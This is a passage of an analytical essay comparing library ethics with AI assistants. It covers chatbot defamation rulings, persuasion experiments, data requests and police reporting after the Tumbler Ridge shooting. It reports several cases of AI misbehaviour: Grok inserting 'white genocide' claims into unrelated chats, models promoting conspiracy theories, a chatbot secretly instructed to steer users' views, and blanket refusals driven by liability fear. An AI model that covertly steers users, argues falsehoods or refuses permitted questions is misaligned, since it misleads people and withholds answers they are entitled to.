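In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over statements by its earlier chatbot, Bard. He alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and gave arguments for executing him. Judge Meghan Adams wrote that the case opened "a new frontier for defamation law", but she decided this first stage on ordinary principles (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

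German courts have gone further. Google often puts an AI-written summary above its search results, and one wrongly accused a publishing business of running subscription scams. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google. It held that a search engine is liable for listing other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, but that Google was directly liable for the summary because it was Google's own content. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes this as a distinction between retrieval and authorship. It also lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way, though Germany's Federal Court of Justice may revisit the question on appeal from Hamm.

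The Georgia and Munich courts differed over how much checking to expect from users. The Georgia judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings. The Munich judges refused to make users responsible for checking the summary, which carried no visible warning. According to PPC Land, they also thought Google could itself compare the summary with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors. An assistant explaining a pasted page of the *Protocols* can likewise compare its explanation with the page.

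Companies sometimes argue that the user is responsible. In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. xAI was also then defending lawsuits that blamed it for what Grok produced, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Both claims could be right, since the law often holds more than one person responsible for the same harm.

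Where hateful text is illegal, it matters who wrote it, even if the text names nobody. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and in February 2026 police searched X's Paris office as part of an investigation that covers Holocaust denial generated by Grok (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

The Munich court draws its line much earlier than the ethical one. On its reasoning, even a careful answer to "What is the *Protocols*?" is the company's own statement, and only a list of links is not. It seems fair to make a company answer for what its assistant says. But if courts punished every error, however careful the company had been, the safest policy would be to refuse any question that named a living Holocaust denier. Readers would then lose accurate answers, much as Smith's customers would have lost lawful books. Requiring reasonable care and prompt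 correction would avoid most of that loss. Google would have failed even this test in Munich, because the publishers had complained three times and the court found that Google still hadn't checked the summary against its sources.

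## How do scale, persuasion and record-keeping change the case?

If an AI company feared lawsuits and made its assistant refuse every question about living Holocaust deniers, all its users would lose those answers on the same day. Libraries rarely fail all their readers at once, because when one town's library turns down a book, the next town's may have bought it, and a reader can often get a copy through interlibrary loan. Someone who goes to the shelf for *Mein Kampf* will also usually find rival books nearby, such as histories of the Nazi dictatorship, whereas an assistant normally writes a single answer.

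Librarians' ethics depends on different libraries keeping different books, more than the profession's codes acknowledge. A town librarian can reject a Holocaust denial book with a clear conscience partly because a research library somewhere keeps a copy.

### One company's rule

Suppose each library wrongly rejects a certain book one time in ten, and libraries decide independently. A reader who can try three libraries will fail to find the book only one time in a thousand. If everyone instead relies on one company with the same error rate, the reader will fail one time in ten, because there is nowhere else to try.

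Real libraries are less independent than this, since their librarians read the same review journals and Hoopla supplied the same Holocaust denial titles to thousands of libraries. AI assistants also come from several companies. The difference is therefore one of degree, but a large one, because hundreds of millions of people talk to a few chatbots every week.

On 30 October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would limit what ChatGPT tells users about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, including details that anyone can find on other websites. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", though people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

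OpenAI has a good reason to ignore users' explanations, because anyone can type a false one. But this means a historian of terrorism and a journalist checking an official account face the same limits as an admirer of the killer. New Zealand's censor had a similar worry about the Christchurch manifesto but offered researchers and journalists a permit. OpenAI's rule would restrict historians less if a town library adopted it, because they could use the library in the next town.

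A company can also influence public debate by choosing what its assistant will argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that companies could gain power this way even if everyone had equal access to their models. ALA worries that a few companies control AI development and that their incentives don't match the public good.

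### Second opinions, settings and audits

The easiest remedy is to ask another company's assistant, which works if the companies decide independently. When Clarivate's research tool failed on the Tulsa massacre, EBSCO's did not, so a student with access to both could have got an answer. But she would first have had to realise that the tool was at fault, not her topic.

An assistant can also link to several sources instead of asking users to trust its own summary. It can link to the best case on each side of a dispute about values, such as whether a country should ban Holocaust denial, and to the evidence on a question of fact. This is only a partial remedy, because the same company chooses all the links and many people won't open any.

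User settings can restore some choice. A historian might turn off stock warnings, or ask for quotations without commentary. ALA wants library users to be able to opt out of AI products where possible, and libraries to keep predictable, non-personalised ways of searching, such as browsing by subject. But some settings would make things worse, such as one that let each user choose the assistant's politics. Each person would then hear only one side, even if the assistant offered a variety of views overall.

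Published rules let outsiders object to a policy before it has done much harm. But a company may not follow its own rules, and a user can't tell from one answer what the assistant has left out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recommend independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for political changes in its answers. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed this without an audit, but without one they would find it much harder to notice that an assistant had stopped mentioning a massacre.

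### A book can't answer back

When a reader spots a contradiction in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the text can't change to explain it away. An AI assistant can answer each objection as she raises it, so the library's reasons for trusting readers may not fully apply to assistants.

Much of the research on AI persuasion began with a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI system that argued against it. Encouragingly, their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot can ask which detail convinced someone of a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks, whereas a person writing a book on the attacks has to guess.

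The same ability can be used to promote falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it, and people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

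| Version of the model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | Belief fell 12.1 points | Belief rose 13.6 points |
| Ordinary version | Fell 12.9 | Rose 11.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to argue truthfully | Fell 11.0 | Rose 4.6 |

On average, then, truth had no clear advantage when the model was free to invent evidence. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments removed most of the model's ability to mislead. In some of those conversations, the model set out the facts and argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

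The instruction didn't remove that power entirely, because a model can mislead people with true statements. A racist pamphlet can do the same by listing real crimes committed by members of one group and leaving out everyone else's. Checking each item on the list would turn up nothing false, so an assistant that explains such a pamphlet has to say what is missing as well as what is wrong.

People who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims. Afterwards, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. Corrections can therefore help people who receive them, but an extremist recruiter is unlikely to provide any.

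The last experiment compared newer models from four companies and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for the theories when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists promoting falsehoods, though three of these four companies had not done so.

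### Against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. Most of the conversations were about policy. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win £1,000.

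The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points out of 100, while AI moved it by about 13. The gap shrank but didn't close after the debaters had eight more hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said at any point. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

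The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner had made many false claims.

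This is awkward for ALA's Freedom to Read Statement, which states that Americans can be trusted to recognise propaganda. Someone reading a pamphlet can stop at a suspicious figure and look it up. In a fast conversation with a chatbot, she would face thirty more claims before she finished checking the first. ALA's trust may be justified when readers have time and other books, but less so when a chatbot makes claims faster than they can check them.

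When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of hints

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a chosen subject, so the results don't show how much an assistant could change opinions in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

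Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a vote, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale showed a slight effect.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did usually saw only a passing remark, but they still rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and were less willing to recommend it.

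The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, and the British results suggest that much of it would have faded. But timing doesn't explain the whole gap. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was still less than a third as large.

For hateful material, this suggests that a hidden racist instruction is less dangerous than it sounds, at least if the assistant has to be subtle to avoid detection. A long, open argument that the user has asked for is more dangerous. An assistant that states the believers' case for the *Protocols* should therefore stop once it has answered that case, rather than keep pressing the user to agree.

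Openness matters even when the assistant is right. A user who asks whether the *Protocols* is genuine has invited a correction, and an assistant can tailor one to his reasons better than any book could. Steering him towards approved opinions over several weeks without telling him would be quite different. A librarian who secretly did this to her readers would rightly lose their trust.

### What the experiments can't say about radicalisation

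None of these experiments shows whether an assistant can turn someone into a violent extremist or talk one out of extremism. The participants were adult survey volunteers who mostly discussed ordinary policies or conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues chose undecided people. The researchers measured opinions, donations and willingness to post online, but not whether people joined a movement or hurt anyone, which they could not ethically have tried to cause.

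Radicalisation often involves friends, loneliness and a sense of grievance as well as beliefs. A lonely teenager might talk to an agreeable chatbot every night for a year, which is very different from a 14-minute conversation about housing policy.

The preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that a model instructed to weaken people's views on subjects such as immigration made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days. When instructed to strengthen their views, the model had no detectable effect. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that agree with their users, but people already half committed to a racist movement may respond differently from people with ordinary opinions about immigration.

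Rare effects are also nearly impossible to see in studies of this size. If an assistant raised the number of people who become violent from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a study of 3,160 people would probably include no one who became violent. Among 100 million users, there would be 1,000 more violent people. The experiments can't rule out such an effect, and they provide no evidence that it is happening.

### Who knows what you asked?

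People can read about hateful movements more freely if nobody records what they read. ALA's Code of Ethics protects the confidentiality of "information sought or received" as well as what users borrow, so it also covers questions they ask at the desk. Many libraries go further and delete the link between a reader and a book once the book is returned, so that they have no record of the loan to hand over.

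Librarians in Connecticut defended the confidentiality of patron records in 2005. The FBI sent a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, to Library Connection, which ran a shared computer system for libraries in the state. The FBI wanted records of who had used a library computer, and it forbade the recipients to tell anyone about the letter. Four librarians refused to comply and went to court, where a judge ruled against the gag. In 2006 the government dropped the gag and then the demand.

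A conversation with an assistant usually reveals far more than a loan record. A loan record for *Mein Kampf* doesn't show why the reader wanted it. The mother worried about her son's neo-Nazi slogan might tell an assistant his age, his friends' names and what he said at dinner. ALA advises libraries to forbid staff from entering reading histories or reference questions into AI systems that the library hasn't formally approved for that use, but it can't stop readers from entering the same things at home.

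OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025. Of these, 75 asked for content, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. In the first half of 2026 it received 794 requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are small for a company of its size, and they don't show how many requests concerned extremism.

OpenAI also looks for danger without waiting for a request. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what users write and do. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it in context and can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police.

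If a library did this, a machine would read every question, and staff would look through a reader's past questions whenever the machine raised an alarm. Most librarians would find that appalling. But a library has people in the room who may notice a threat, while an assistant's maker has only the text.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to Canadian police. The attacker then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems detected possible misuse related to violence, but had not told the police.

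OpenAI already had a procedure in 2025 that let its reviewers report imminent threats, but it didn't use it. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, told Canadian ministers that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to contact the police.

On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had changed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. She said OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account if it discovered it today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In its published policy, OpenAI now says its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a method and a time.

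The minister, Evan Solomon, also said that OpenAI would review old cases and report any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. No Canadian law had settled the matter. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, noted that restricting who may use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reported that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's conversations. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting.

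The Connecticut librarians acted honourably in refusing to hand over records, but their case is a weak precedent for withholding the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The librarians were protecting readers from a secret demand that no judge had approved. The Tumbler Ridge attacker is dead, the demands are public, and the records may show how OpenAI itself behaved. Follman (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* that the chatbot gave the attacker advice. Confidentiality exists to protect users, and a company shouldn't be able to use it to avoid questions about its own product. The conversations may name other people, which is a reason for a court or the commissioner to read them privately before anyone publishes them.

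### Should a company call the police?

The case for reporting is simple when a user describes a plan to kill someone. A librarian who overheard such a plan would call the police, and it is hard to imagine her colleagues objecting. Sometimes nobody else knows about the plan, and refusing to help or banning the user may not be enough to stop it, because the user can carry on without the assistant or go to another company.

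It is much less clear what to do about a user who is obsessed with past killers but has described no plan. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have saved eight lives in Tumbler Ridge. It might have led to help or a search of the house, or the police might have found nothing they could act on. A reviewer at the time would have seen the warning signs among many similar conversations that came to nothing, so they would have been less obvious than they look after the massacre.

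Scale makes that problem worse. Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that its monitoring catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users. Reviewers will have to tell those 90 dangerous people from about 10,000 harmless ones. They will clear most of the harmless ones, but they can't meet anyone they review, and a novelist's notes may look like a confession. A mistaken report can send armed police to the home of that novelist, or of someone who is ill or frightened.

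Monitoring may also drive away people who ought to ask. A young man half persuaded by a neo-Nazi group might put his doubts to an assistant because he is ashamed to tell anyone he knows. If he thinks the police may read the conversation, he might take his questions to the group instead. No one knows how often this happens, and the people it affects are unlikely to complain.

The risk also depends on which police receive the report. A company that operates worldwide may deal with governments that call opposition leaders extremists. The criteria OpenAI developed after Tumbler Ridge might work well with the Canadian police but do great harm in a dictatorship, where even a truthful report about a planned protest could get someone tortured.

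These objections justify a narrow rule for reporting. A company should report evidence that someone intends to hurt people, such as a murder plan, but never an interest in hateful material by itself. Asking for the *Protocols*, or for ten neo-Nazi pamphlets, should not make the company more likely to report someone to the police. Bunge's standard for librarians, reasonably clear and certain knowledge of intent, is a good starting point. It may be slightly too strict for mass murder, since many people could die while a company waits for certainty. But OpenAI's criteria are "flexible", so outsiders can't tell how much less certainty the company requires.

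OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge whether this is far too many or far too few, outsiders would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real danger, how many led them to someone harmless, and in which countries. OpenAI has promised to publish its first community safety report, with relevant data and anonymised examples, in early 2027.
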